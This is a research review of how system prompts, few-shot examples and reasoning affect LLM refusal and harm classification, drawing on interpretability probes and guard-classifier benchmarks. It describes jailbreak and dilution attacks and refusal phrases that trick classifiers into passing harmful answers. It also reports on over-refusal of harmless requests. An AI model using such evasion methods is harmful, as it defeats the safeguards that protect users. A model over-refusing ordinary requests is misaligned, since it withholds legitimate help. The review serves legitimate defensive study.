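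The results don't show the predicted effect of length. Wang and colleagues say that refusing examples weakened the task prompt more than harmless ones because they were longer, but they print only one example of each kind, and the refusing one, at 22 words, is shorter. The difference in average loss also depends on the reasoning mode. Without reasoning, the task prompt lost an average of 6.9 points with refusing examples and 7.0 with harmless ones. The content of the examples mattered much more within individual models. On Qwen3-8B, harmless examples raised the task prompt's safe rate by 4.7 points, while refusing ones lowered it by 10.7. On Llama-2, harmless examples lowered it by 9.7 points, and refusing ones hardly changed it.

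Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are hypotheses and leave attention analysis to future work. One of their tables lists rising attention entropy (more evenly spread attention) among the observations, but they did not measure attention. Two simple tests would help show whether length causes the loss. If it does, replacing the examples with neutral text of the same length should lower the safe rate just as much, and repeating the task instruction after the examples should restore it.

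### Measurements inside the model

Mou and colleagues did look inside one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but not at its attention weights. They took Claude 3's answer to the plain harmful request as the target and calculated how sensitive Llama-2's prediction error on that answer was to each word of the input. If g_w is the resulting gradient for word w, its score is

s_w = (‖g_w‖ − min) / (max − min),

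where min and max are the smallest and largest gradient sizes in the input. In their slides, Mou and colleagues explain that a higher score means that the word has a greater impact on the output.

For a plain request to write a bomb-making tutorial, the highest scores fell on the words "write" and "tutorial". After the researchers added a jailbreak, the scores on the request spread out and more of the weight fell on the surrounding text. They saw a similar shift when they asked the model to judge content. They concluded that models focus on the added text to follow it, and that this makes safety measures fail.

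The evidence is suggestive but limited to sample inputs from one model, none of which tests few-shot examples. The scoring also gives the most influential word in every input a score of 1, so scores can be compared within an input but not between inputs. Jailbreak text that changes the model's answer will also tend to score highly on a measure of influence, so a high score could show that the attack worked without explaining why.

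Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, measured a different kind of dilution, in an attack that surrounds a harmful question with harmless material. They trained two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect harm in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe at the harmful question gave a 0.907 probability of harm. The score of the other probe, at the end of the input, fell from 0.846 to 0.171 as the amount of harmless material increased. Activity along the refusal direction also weakened. The model still represented the harm at the question, but less of that information reached the end of the input, where the model begins to answer or refuse.

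Several of their results are evidence against a simple loss of attention to the harmful question. The model paid more attention to that question when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Adding irrelevant text until the input was more than four times as long only lowered the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 82% to 79%. Training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to inputs of this kind lowered the average success rate on Llama from 41.3% to 0.5%, with little loss of mathematical accuracy. This is also evidence against a fixed limit on attention, which would be hard to train away so completely.

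The attack used harmless questions without answers, so it differs from a few-shot prompt. When Kim and colleagues put 12 or 128 harmless questions with answers before a plain harmful request, Llama gave no harmful answers. Harmless examples therefore did not weaken this model's refusal, at least without a jailbreak template.

Diluted harm signals might explain some of the losses that Wang and colleagues found, especially with harmless examples. But this explanation applies to both role and task prompts, which Kim and colleagues didn't compare. Researchers could use the same probes with each prompt, with and without examples, to see whether the role prompt preserves the signal better.

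### Reasoning modes under attack

Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, was the model that worsened the average result for role prompts. Wang and colleagues found it less safe in this mode than in standard mode under every condition.

| Safe rate for Qwen3-8B on AdvBench | Standard mode | Reasoning mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no defence | 99.0% | 97.3% | 1.7 points |
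| Attacks, no defence | 75.6% | 52.0% | 23.6 points |
| Attacks, role prompt | 98.8% | 90.8% | 8.0 points |
| Attacks, role prompt + harmless examples | 99.8% | 85.8% | 14.0 points |
| Attacks, role prompt + refusing examples | 96.9% | 77.6% | 19.3 points |
| Attacks, task prompt | 93.1% | 77.4% | 15.7 points |
| Attacks, task prompt + harmless examples | 97.8% | 72.5% | 25.3 points |
| Attacks, task prompt + refusing examples | 82.4% | 61.5% | 20.9 points |

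Pangu showed the same pattern without a defence. When it reasoned, its safe rate fell from 99.8% to 75.0% on plain requests and from 84.3% to 42.1% under attack. The paper reports that attacks lowered the safe rates of the reasoning modes by 20% to 45% more than those of the standard modes, but the extra fall was about 22 points for Qwen3-8B and 17 for Pangu.

The role prompt narrowed the gap in attack success between Qwen3-8B's reasoning and standard modes, and adding examples widened it again. The role prompt cut attack success by 38.8 percentage points in reasoning mode and 23.2 in standard mode. Relative to the starting rates, however, the reduction was smaller in reasoning mode, at 81% compared with 95% in standard mode.

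Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives an attack another chance to influence the model, but they did not examine the reasoning to test this. Scoring could also explain part of the difference, because a model may write something harmful while reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. If the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, that would help explain why many of Pangu's answers to plain requests were counted both as refusals and as unsafe.

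In other research, reasoning didn't always make models less safe. Kim and colleagues found that turning on a thinking mode partly protected models against their attack. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* describes training models on step-by-step reasoning that follows written safety guidelines, until they can apply the guidelines without seeing them. It reports that this significantly improves how well safety carries over to unfamiliar situations. By contrast, the two R1-based models never refused, which Hu and colleagues blamed on training without safety examples. Safety probably depends more on what a model learns to do while reasoning than on whether it reasons.

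Reasoning models can also benefit from a system prompt, as Grok 4 Fast and the three models in the long-context study did. Those prompts described what the models should consider, whereas Wang and colleagues' refusing examples contained only a request and a short refusal, with no reasoning. Examples that include reasoning might work better, but Wang and colleagues did not test them.

Their practical advice is to combine a role prompt with refusing examples, but to take care with reasoning models. The advice works for three of the four standard models. For Qwen3-8B in standard mode, harmless examples worked better. In its reasoning mode, the role prompt worked best alone, and adding refusing examples raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 22.4%.

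## Do examples and reasoning help a model judge what is harmful?

Developers also use language models to judge whether a text is harmful, and examples seem to help more with this than with refusing under attack. In SG-Bench, three examples lowered the average error on both classification tasks, although most of the gain on one task came from a single model. Asking the models to reason first raised the average error on both tasks, perhaps partly because of how their answers were scored. Reasoning helps newer classifiers little on standard tests, but more when they must apply an unfamiliar written policy. Several of these classifiers can also mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one if it contains a stock refusal sentence.

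### Refusing a request and judging an answer

When Mou and colleagues sent gpt-3.5-turbo their 1,442 harmful requests directly, it gave no harmful answers. But when it had to judge answers to the same requests, it got 20.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 10.6% of the safety judgements wrong. Random guessing would get 50% wrong on both tasks.

These figures are not on the same scale. Every request in the first test is harmful, so a model that refused everything would have a perfect score. In the safety judgements, half of the answers are harmful and half are harmless. If TPR and FPR are the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the model labels unsafe, its error rate is

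½ × (1 − TPR) + ½ × FPR.

When half the test items are safe and half are unsafe, a model that labels everything safe, or everything unsafe, is wrong half the time. ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, had an error rate of 50.1%. A single error rate doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms.

Refusing a request and judging an answer also require different skills. A model can refuse by reacting to the request alone, but to judge an answer it has to read text that it should neither obey nor continue, and then reply in a fixed format. Mou and colleagues suggest that safety training is designed for writing answers rather than classifying them.

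### Three examples

Mou and colleagues wrote three examples by hand for each classification task and added them to the prompt. In a separate condition, they used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows error rates for nine of the 13 models.

| Error rate | Multiple choice | With three examples | With reasoning | Safety judgements | With three examples | With reasoning |
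|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.3% | 12.5% | 13.9% | 7.7% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.5% | 24.7% | 8.4% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 20.5% | 16.3% | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.1% | 23.4% | 78.4% | 43.0% | 15.6% | 68.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 31.6% | 33.4% | 47.1% | 32.3% | 22.0% | 44.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 56.2% | 50.8% | 64.4% | 26.7% | 34.7% | 43.6% |
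| Qwen1.5-7B | 46.6% | 39.7% | 26.8% | 36.9% | 14.3% | 41.2% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 19.6% | 50.1% | 14.9% | 48.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 15.8% | 5.6% | 18.2% | 15.2% | 17.7% | 32.5% |
| Mean of all 13 models | 26.5% | 21.5% | 30.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% | 36.4% |

Mou and colleagues write that almost all models discriminated better with examples. This fairly describes the safety judgements, where ten of the 13 models improved, but five models got worse on multiple choice. Llama-3-8B also accounts for two-thirds of the fall in the multiple-choice average, which without it would have fallen only from 23.2% to 21.4%.

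Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B made the fewest multiple-choice errors without examples, and all four made more errors with them. GPT-4 Turbo's error rate nearly quadrupled. Perhaps the examples mainly showed weaker models what kind of reply the task required. A model that already understood the task would gain little from this and might copy an accidental pattern, such as which letter was correct in the examples. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

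### Why did reasoning increase errors?

With chain-of-thought prompting, 11 of the 13 models made more errors on multiple choice and 12 made more on the safety judgements. Mou and colleagues argue that harmful text a model writes while reasoning can bias its subsequent judgement, but they did not report checking the reasoning for such text. The explanation also fits poorly with the results for Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen-7B, whose multiple-choice error rates fell by 20 and 18 points when they reasoned.

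Some of the added errors may be refusals, which count as wrong answers. The three Llama models account for 72% of the total increase on multiple choice and 54% on the safety judgements, and Llama-2-13B already refused many questions without reasoning. Excluding those refusals, it was wrong on 20.6% of the multiple-choice questions, almost the same as gpt-3.5-turbo at 20.4%. Refusals explain much less of Llama-2-7B's result, since it refused only 3.6% of the questions and misjudged 52.6%. Mou and colleagues published this breakdown only for multiple choice without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning led to more refusals.

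An error rate above 50% is worse than chance, which suggests that the model isn't just guessing. It may prefer one of the two answer positions. In Mou and colleagues' template, the harmless answer is option A. If every question follows that order, a model that always picks B will get every question wrong and one that always picks A will get every question right, so low error rates could be as misleading as high ones. Asking each question twice, with the answers swapped, would reveal the bias.

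Mou and colleagues extracted verdicts by matching keywords, which could also misclassify some replies. Matching is easy when the reply is one word, but a page of reasoning may mention both options, and the word "unsafe" contains "safe". Their instructions for the two tasks also asked for a short structured reply without explanation, and that format may be hard for a small model to combine with written reasoning.

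Mou and colleagues looked inside four models for another cause of the errors. They compared each model's internal representations of harmful and harmless answers using the ratio

r = (average distance from an answer to the centre of its class) / (distance between the two centres).

A lower r means that the classes are better separated. The ratio ranked the models in the same order as their average error on the two tasks:

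| Model | r | Average error | Multiple choice | Safety judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1.29 | 15.5% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 27.9% | 15.4% | 40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.63 | 41.5% | 56.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.67 | 41.7% | 46.6% | 36.9% |

The match doesn't hold when the tasks are considered separately. The representations came from the answers in the safety judgements, yet Llama-2-7B made far fewer errors than Mistral on that task, despite its poorer separation. The ratio also can't explain why Llama-2-7B did so much worse on multiple choice than on judgements of the same answers. A model's errors must also depend on how it uses its representations and on the format of the task.

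### Reasoning in newer classifiers

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of refusals and unreadable verdicts in a later experiment, *Reasoning's Razor*. They let a model finish its reasoning, wrote the beginning of the verdict themselves, and compared the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. With this method, reasoning generally raised accuracy, including in ordinary chat models. Their figures imply that a Llama-3 model with eight billion parameters and no extra training was right about 78% of the time when it reasoned. In SG-Bench, Llama-3-8B was right on only 32% of the safety judgements when it reasoned. The two studies used different texts and prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that scoring explains part of SG-Bench's result.

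Reasoning improved accuracy, but it also pushed the models' confidence towards 0% or 100%, even when they were wrong. In one case, a model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. This resembles the bias that Mou and colleagues proposed, although here it led to a false alarm.

Overconfidence matters for a content filter because its operator usually wants to block very few innocent users. Chegini and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. A Llama-3-8B model trained for safety classification then caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem, but classifying without reasoning still worked better. Telling QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised the share of harmful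 texts it caught on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%.

Reasoning may not improve accuracy in models trained specifically as classifiers. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, one to write reasoning before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. The average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for a classifier that takes images as well as text.

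Na also tested whether the reasoning affected the verdict. Regenerating the reasoning and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.1% of inputs. That alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, because different sound arguments can reach the same conclusion. More direct evidence comes from a probe of the model's internal state, which gave the harmful label an average probability of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. The verdict therefore seems to have been largely fixed before the model generated its reasons.

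Reasoning helps more when the rules are unfamiliar. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested both versions on standard benchmarks and on CoSA, which uses custom policies. Some of these policies contradict the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film.

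| F1 score | Standard benchmarks | CoSA |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.818 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.837 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.882 |

One sentence of reasoning was enough on the standard benchmarks, but full reasoning did much better on CoSA. To apply a policy like those in CoSA, a model has to set aside some of what it learned about harm, and reasoning through the policy's text may help it do that. Na likewise expects reasoning to help with rules that depend on one another. Training on reasoning can also help a model that doesn't use it when classifying. A version that Sreedhar and colleagues trained both with and without reasoning scored 0.847 on the standard benchmarks without writing any reasoning.

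### Classifiers that read a written policy

Older safety classifiers apply a list of harms fixed in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* instead describes a model that takes a policy and a piece of content and decides whether the content breaks the policy. A gaming forum, for example, could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating.

According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the policy goes in the system message and the content to be classified goes in the user message, so the system prompt defines what counts as harmful for the classifier. OpenAI advises operators to include four to six short labelled examples from both sides of the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. In its early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model could handle about 10,000. The guide doesn't report how much the examples improve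 accuracy. Operators should test their policy with and without examples, since examples made GPT-4 worse on one of SG-Bench's tasks.

Classifiers of this kind still make many mistakes when several policies apply at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a classification as correct only if the model gets every policy in the prompt right. The 120b model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. A written policy is much easier to change than a trained classifier, but OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

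In mid-2026, even the best models often failed a harder test of the same ability. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies and asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, found the exact set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

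The scoring makes the models look weaker than they would on single rules, because the policies average about 21 rules and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy on each rule would get the exact set about 53% of the time. By the same calculation, 12.9% corresponds to about 91% accuracy per rule. The fall is still substantial, and it occurs where the model can rely least on what it already knows about harm.

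Training on varied policies helps, but the benefit may not carry over to other tests. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on records of agents' actions paired with different policies, so that the same action could be allowed in one example and forbidden in another. Their four-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on their own test, compared with 67.3% for DynaGuard, an earlier classifier of the same size. DynaGuard scored higher on its own developers' benchmark, by 74.2% to 71.8%. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the judge in Wang and colleagues' study, scored only 58.9% on the AdaGuard test, where guessing would give 50%. That low score reflects its fixed list of harms and is weak evidence of how well it recognises ordinary harmful answers.

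### Refusal phrases that hide harm

A model could also judge SG-Bench's answers correctly by recognising how refusals usually sound, without understanding why the other answers are harmful. The harmless answers are refusals written by gpt-3.5-turbo, while the harmful ones begin with a human-written sentence agreeing to help.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that widely used training data encourages this shortcut. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". Training on such data does little to teach a classifier that a response can refuse and then give harmful help anyway.

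To test for the shortcut, the researchers added a refusal sentence to harmful answers and left everything else unchanged. They tried three sentences, including "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", and measured

failure rate = (harmful answers that at least one sentence changes from "harmful" to "unharmful") / (all harmful answers).

They compared this with three control sentences, one of which stated that Paris is the capital of France.

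| Failure rate, sentence at the start | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B, trained on GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B, trained on GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B, trained on Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, trained on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

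Without the refusal sentences, WildGuard flagged only 67.4% of these answers as harmful, so adding the sentences made it miss more than half of the harmful answers it would otherwise have caught. More complete refusals changed more verdicts. "I cannot" alone changed 4.6%, while "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%. GuardReasoner was also vulnerable, even though it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

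Aegis2 includes safe answers that redirect the user or explain the danger, as well as plain refusals. This variety may explain why classifiers trained on it did better, although they also differ from the others in ways the comparison doesn't control for. Feng, Zang and colleagues found and disabled a small set of internal components linked to the shortcut in classifiers already in use. Across seven classifiers, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and they recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

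The shortcut could also distort measurements of safety prompts. If a prompt leads a model to apologise and decline but then help, a vulnerable judge may count the answer as safe, making the prompt look more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues' judge, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, is probably less affected than most, since it had a failure rate of 6.0%. SG-Bench used the first Llama Guard, which Feng, Zang and colleagues did not test. The third version, with eight billion parameters, had a failure rate of 6.4% when the refusal came at the start of the answer and 10.6% when it came at the end.

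## Do safety prompts improve recognition of harm or only increase refusal?

Ordinary safety prompts seem mainly to make models more likely to refuse requests, including some harmless ones. The small chat models in the main experiment already distinguished plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones without a safety prompt, so a prompt could do little to improve recognition. The experiment did not include disguised requests, which models can fail to recognize as harmful, so a safety prompt may still help with those.

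### Two hypotheses

Zheng and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a safety prompt reduces harmful answers. The first is that the model can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests well, and the prompt helps it recognise harm. The second is that the model already recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, and the prompt makes refusal more likely. Refusals of harmless requests help distinguish these explanations, because they should increase if the prompt makes the model generally readier to refuse, but not if it only improves recognition.

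The researchers needed requests that differed in harm and little else, so they had gpt-3.5-turbo write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative to deceive others and how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. They dropped every pair whose harmless question gpt-3.5-turbo refused, checked the rest by hand and matched the two groups for length. This left 100 harmful queries averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8.

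Zheng and colleagues then had the eight chat models answer each query 20 times, without a safety prompt and with Meta's, Mistral's and the shortened Meta prompt. They also recorded the top layer's hidden state at the last input token, which is the list of numbers the model uses to predict the first token of its answer.

They used principal component analysis to plot these states for each model along the two directions in which they varied most. They then fitted one straight boundary between harmful and harmless queries, and another between queries the model tended to refuse and those it tended to answer. They took the direction perpendicular to the second boundary as the refusal direction, along which refusal becomes more likely.

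### Both kinds of query move towards refusal

Harmful and harmless queries formed largely separate groups before the researchers added any safety prompt, even in models that often answered the harmful ones. Adding a prompt did not noticeably widen the separation, but all three prompts moved the queries in similar directions, usually at least partly along the refusal direction. The movement was clearest for harmful queries, though models also became more likely to refuse harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore rejected the first hypothesis, that safety prompts improve recognition of harm, and accepted the second, that they increase refusal.

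| No prompt → Meta's prompt | Harmful queries answered | Harmless queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |
| CodeLlama-instruct | 4% → 1% | 6% → 20% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| Orca-2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% |
| Mistral-instruct v0.1 | 65% → 20% | 0% → 5% |
| Mistral-instruct v0.2 | 27% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% → 12% | 0% → 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210 | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% |
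| Mean | 37.0% → 5.4% | 1.4% → 7.9% |

On a second set of 100 harmless queries, kept out of the analysis, the safety prompt raised refusals from 1% to 19% for Llama-2 and from 3% to 22% for CodeLlama. These two models hardly needed the prompt, so its main effect was to make them refuse more harmless queries.

For someone who asks only once, the increase in refusals of harmless queries is smaller than these figures suggest. The published counts show that a query counted as refused if even one of its 20 answers was a refusal. On the first set of queries, refusals rose only from 2.7% to 5.6% of Llama-2's individual answers. The rule inflates the figures for harmful queries in the same way. Across the eight models, the share of individual answers to these queries that Llama Guard judged unsafe fell from 18.7% to 0.5%.

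### A prompt optimised to push the two apart

If a model already separates harmful from harmless queries, a suitable prompt should be able to increase refusals of only the harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues built such a prompt using Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). DRO leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens.

Let x₀ be the hidden state of a query after the original prompt and x_θ its state after the adjusted prompt θ. A function f, fitted on the first four principal components, scores how far a state lies along the refusal direction. The main loss for one query is

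L(θ) = −l × log σ(f(x_θ) − f(x₀)) − (1 − l) × log(1 − σ(f(x_θ) − f(x₀))),

where l is 1 for a harmful query and 0 for a harmless one, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a harmful query only the first term counts, and it shrinks as the query moves towards refusal. For a harmless query only the second counts, and it shrinks as the query moves away. The full method adds a term that keeps harmful and harmless queries distinguishable and another that penalises changes outside the four components, which protects the general quality of the answers.

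| Average over eight models | Meta's prompt | After DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful AdvBench requests answered | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| AdvBench requests with adversarial suffix answered | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Held-out harmless queries refused | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Wins against a reference model on ordinary tasks | 62.5% | 63.5% |

The two main gains came mostly from different models. The first Mistral model, which went from 62% to 6%, accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement on AdvBench. Llama-2 and CodeLlama accounted for about 70% of the fall in over-refusal.

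The researchers also trained with parts of the loss removed. Without the main term, which moves queries along the refusal direction, the models still answered 10.0% of the AdvBench requests, hardly fewer than with Meta's prompt, even though the training still rewarded keeping harmful and harmless queries apart. Without the term for keeping them apart, the models answered 0.5%. Moving queries along the refusal direction therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction. This supports the second hypothesis, but if the models already distinguished harmful from harmless queries well, training them to separate the two further could not have helped much.

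DRO reduced both kinds of error at once, which also shows that a safety prompt doesn't have to cause over-refusal. But developers can't type the improved prompt into a text box, because the improvement comes from small numerical changes to the prompt's embeddings that can't be put into words. Converting the adjusted embeddings to the nearest ordinary tokens recovered the original prompt exactly in 18 of 24 cases and a slightly different one in the other six. Making the changes requires access to the model's internals.

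### What the plots could miss

The inference from the plots is strongest for requests like the ones tested. Zheng and colleagues describe their queries as unambiguous and note that real ones may not be. They also removed some of the hardest cases by dropping the pairs in which gpt-3.5-turbo refused the harmless question. If a model already separates harmful queries from harmless ones almost perfectly, a prompt can't improve its recognition of them much.

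The plots also show only part of each hidden state. The share of variance in the first two components ranges from 23% in CodeLlama to 55% in Llama-2. The researchers also plotted the next four components and saw no better separation, but all six together still leave out 28% to 67% of the variance. A direction with little variance can still carry information about harm. A more sensitive test would be to train a classifier on the full hidden state and test it on new queries with and without the prompt.

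Recognition has room to improve on harder requests. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that the internal reading of harm in Gemma-4-31B falls when the same request is worded less explicitly.

A prompt that tells a model where to look for harm might help in such cases. The system prompt that improved safety in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* may have worked this way, because the harm in those attacks only becomes visible once the model puts the fragments together. Or it may simply have made the models more likely to refuse. Its effect on refusals of 100 sensitive but harmless queries differed between models, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

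### Separate representations of harm and refusal

The term "refusal direction" describes an effect, and the concept behind that effect is harder to establish. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs as a difference of averages,

r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests),

taken at the template tokens that follow the request. When they added r to the activations, chat models refused harmless requests too. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga could be dangerous. The model may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or it may have started a refusal and then supplied a reason to fit. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

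Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish recognition of harm from refusal. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which comes from the template. They focused on the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the hidden states for these cases grouped by harm, so an accepted harmful request was closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the input, they grouped by behaviour, and the same request was closer to accepted harmless ones.

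The two positions therefore gave separate directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Pushing a harmless request along either direction can make the model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represents. To find out, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer.

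| Request under discussion | Normal answer | Harmfulness changed | Refusal increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" | "No" |

The researchers reversed both answers by increasing the harmfulness signal for the cake and reducing it for the bomb. Increasing the refusal signal gave "No" in both cases, although that is the wrong answer for the bomb. The refusal signal apparently produces words that sound like a refusal, whatever they mean in context.

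Zheng and colleagues read the last token of the input, where refusal dominates in Zhao and colleagues' results, so that may have been a poor place to look for better recognition of harm. A system prompt comes before the request, so it can also influence the representation at the end of the request. Repeating the comparison there would test more directly whether safety prompts improve recognition.

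The two sets of results are not fully consistent. Zheng and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless queries at the last token even in models that answered many of the harmful ones, so some information about harm must reach that position. Accepted harmful requests may lie closer to the harmless group without overlapping it. The studies also used different models and layers.

Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. Against those attacks, a safety prompt could help by restoring the refusal signal, without improving recognition. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the direction of the harmfulness signal can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A general instruction to refuse may therefore be easier for a model to apply across categories than a general instruction to notice harm.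 *HARC* (2026) tries to close the gap between recognition and refusal by using fine-tuning, rather than a prompt, to couple the two directions.

### From attention layers to refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) traced where recognition of harm and refusal arise in language models. Each layer of a transformer runs an attention step and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, which processes each token separately. The researchers examined 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each pair made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The models had between one and 27 billion parameters.

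To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier on the output of each step to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. To measure refusal, they converted the model's internal state h into a score z for every possible next token and calculated

R(h) = log Σ exp(z of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(z of compliance tokens).

A step contributes to refusal if it raises R. The researchers subtracted the average contribution for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so a step that pushed all prompts equally towards refusal would score zero.

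In all 36 models, harm was easier to read from the attention steps than from the MLP steps, especially in early layers. In all 18 post-trained models, the MLP steps contributed more to refusal than the attention steps did, mostly near the end of the network. Post-training raised the MLP contribution in every pair of base and post-trained models, and the median share of positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the layers grew from 23% to 64%. Post-training did not systematically make harm easier to read.

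A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so Weng and colleagues also altered the attention steps, which shifted the final refusal score. When they then restored the later MLP steps to their original values, much of the shift disappeared. This suggests that the MLP steps turn recognition into refusal.

The study concerns training, and its internal measurements don't compare a model with and without a safety prompt. It still makes the second hypothesis more plausible, because post-training appears to work similarly, strengthening refusal in models that could already detect harm. The study also confirms that recognition can fail. Across three models, the attack that wraps a harmful request in an innocent-looking task gave the weakest recognition signals and succeeded most often. Raising refusal alone would be an imprecise defense against such an attack, since the model has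 less information to distinguish it from an ordinary task.

### Discrimination and readiness to refuse in newer models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the same question by measuring the behaviour of 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They wrote 72 system prompts of eight kinds. For example, some told the model to prioritise refusing, and others told it to answer directly or ask for clarification. Each kind came in a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a rule for uncertain cases.

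They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two things from the tendency to report one of them. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals track harm better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

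The kind of prompt affected c much more than d′. Average c was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it was lower with the latter in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those with a rule for uncertain cases, but d′ did not differ significantly (2.36 and 2.41).

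The kind of prompt had a small effect on d′. Average d′ was highest with prompts that favoured answering (2.46) and lower with prompts that asked for clarification (2.28) or evidence (2.25). It varied far more between models, from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

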